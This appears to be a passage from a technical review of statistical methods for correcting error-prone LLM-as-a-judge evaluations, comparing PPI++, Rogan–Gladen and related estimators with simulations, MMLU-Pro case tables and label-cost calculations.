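PPI++ is as precise as 474 human labels alone, while the other two methods are less precise than using the existing human labels without the judge. PPI++ reduces the variance of that human-only estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the phi coefficient times the share of responses that people didn't label. Phi is about 0.64 for this judge. If it were 0.50, the reduction could not exceed 25%, however many responses the judge labelled. Judges with a high phi are therefore useful here too.

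In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI++ has the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no labels. PPI has the next lowest, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator has the highest of the three. In their simulations, when the judge's TPR and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

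They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But each sample contained only 41 to 49 labels, and by our calculation an ordinary interval from the labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were too weak to add useful information, and PPI++ did better than Rogan–Gladen mainly because it gave their verdicts little weight.

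PPI++ needs a new, representative labelled sample of each model's benchmark responses. Fiedler shows that if evaluators reuse one model's labels for the others, the only weight that keeps the estimate unbiased is $1/J$, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

### When a shared correction makes a comparison worse

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points, and a judge whose $J$ differed between them. In one set of simulations, the difference in $J$ stayed at 0.05 while the judge got worse overall. Intervals that used the same correction for both models contained the true accuracy gap less often than they should have, even at moderate values of $J$.

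In the other set, $J$ stayed at 0.3 on the first model and increased on the second. By the time the difference in $J$ reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw gap, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with separate labels stayed reliable throughout. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed much of the bias but were noisier.

A shared correction can do harm because it divides the whole measured gap by $J$, including the part that comes from unequal error rates. That part, $\delta$ in the earlier notation, becomes $\delta/J$.

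Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The answer key gave the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, and the shared correction took its error rates from Qwen's answers only. The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

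| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ on Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw gap | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

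In biology, Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 1% of Qwen's, which reversed the order of the two models. The shared correction then divided the wrong gap by 0.38, making it 2.6 times as large. The corrected gap's 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong order. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

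PPI++ ranked the models correctly in biology but estimated Gemma 3's lead at about three times its true size. Its confidence intervals excluded the true gap for one judge and nearly excluded it for the other. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration sample is one possible explanation.

In maths, the two models were almost tied. The raw gaps and the shared corrections both showed Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ gave gaps of less than one point, with intervals that included zero, so an evaluator would have correctly concluded that the test couldn't separate the models.

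Fiedler repeated the study with law and engineering questions. In all eight combinations of subject and judge, the shared correction gave a less accurate estimate of the true gap than the raw rates did. PPI++ gave a more accurate estimate than the raw rates in six. In the other two, the raw gap was almost exactly right, but only because large errors on the two models happened to cancel.

Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ on each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval before using a shared correction. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning against sharing the correction, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that sharing it will work. In maths, the shared correction failed even though the intervals for the difference included zero.

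Evaluators should also compare TPR and FPR separately. In engineering, Mistral Large's FPR was 16 points higher on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, a difference too large to be due to chance. Its TPR was also slightly higher on Gemma 3, which partly offset the higher FPR in $J$, so the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The gap between the two models' violation rates was 9.3 points under the raw labels, but the true gap was 1.2 points.

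These labels record whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful. We can therefore infer little about safety judges from the sizes of the errors, especially since Fiedler hid the final answers from the judges. The same algebra still applies to safety judges. In biology, most of the error came from the gap in TPR, because about three quarters of the answers were correct and so counted as positives. When violations are rare, a gap in FPR would cause most of the error, and a shared correction would enlarge that error in the same way.

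### Methods for few labels

With only a few dozen labels, estimates of TPR and FPR can be very inaccurate. To limit this error, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both rates to plausible ranges. It calculates a 75% credible interval for each rate from the labelled responses, then finds the combination of violation rate, TPR and FPR that best fits all the data while keeping TPR and FPR within their intervals.

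This introduces some bias but reduces variance. If the ranges are wrong, collecting more data won't remove the bias. Errors in the FPR matter most when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 3%, they cause about 32 times as much bias as equal errors in the TPR.

On safe and unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an older model, the method lowered the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Adding roughly 10% more labels would have the same effect. Dividing the responses into groups by the judge's confidence lowered the error by over 30% when labels were scarce. These tests estimated one model's rate at a time, and a small bias that differs between models could still change a close ranking.

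In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that a judge's yes-or-no labels can determine the true order of the models without any human labels, provided the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. The labels don't determine the models' true violation rates. With three or more levels, such as a harm score from 1 to 5, even the order may be impossible to determine without further assumptions.

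Their Bayesian method therefore gives each model a range of possible ranks. Evaluators choose how much the judge's behaviour may vary between models and see how much the ranges widen. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, two weak judges ranked 19 models. The method's 95% ranges contained the true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for ranges based only on sampling error. On a set of maths problems with three score levels, the share of ranges containing the true rank rose from 56% to 72% when the method allowed the judge's behaviour to vary somewhat between models, and to 90% when it allowed a lot of variation.

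Such ranges show uncertainty that a single ranking leaves out, but they depend on how much variation the evaluators assume. Without labels, the evaluators can't check whether the judge treats one model more harshly than another.

### A judge that flags nothing

No correction can recover a ranking from a judge that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

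If the TPR and FPR are both zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is zero divided by zero, and any true rate fits the data. When such a check does flag some conversations, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true defect rate is three to six times the measured rate.

In 125 of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug, but the program recorded a failure only when the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. If a judge reports no violations, evaluators should therefore read its raw output before concluding that it can't detect any.

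### The cost of checking each model

Suppose two models have true violation rates of 3% and 4%, and a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% on both. The expected measured rates are 4.6% and 5.5%. If the FPR on the safer model were just over 2.9% instead, the order would reverse.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FPRs of 2% and 2.9% at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about 4,600 harmless responses from each model, which means labelling about 4,800 random responses per model. With about 5,300 labels per model, they could compare the violation rates directly with the same reliability and wouldn't need the judge.

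Evaluators can check the FPR with far fewer labels by reviewing only the responses that the judge flags, because these include every false alarm. If the judge flags about 5% of 6,000 responses from each model, that is roughly 300 labels per model. Removing the false alarms from the count is the same as multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did for attacks. The remaining rate is the TPR times the true violation rate.

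Unequal TPRs could still reverse the order, but only if the judge caught less than 67.5% of the violations from the model with the 4% rate while catching 90% of the safer model's. Detecting a difference that large takes about 48 violations from each model, and finding that many from the safer model takes about 1,600 random responses. Reviewers need to read random responses rather than only flagged ones, because the flagged ones don't include the violations the judge missed.
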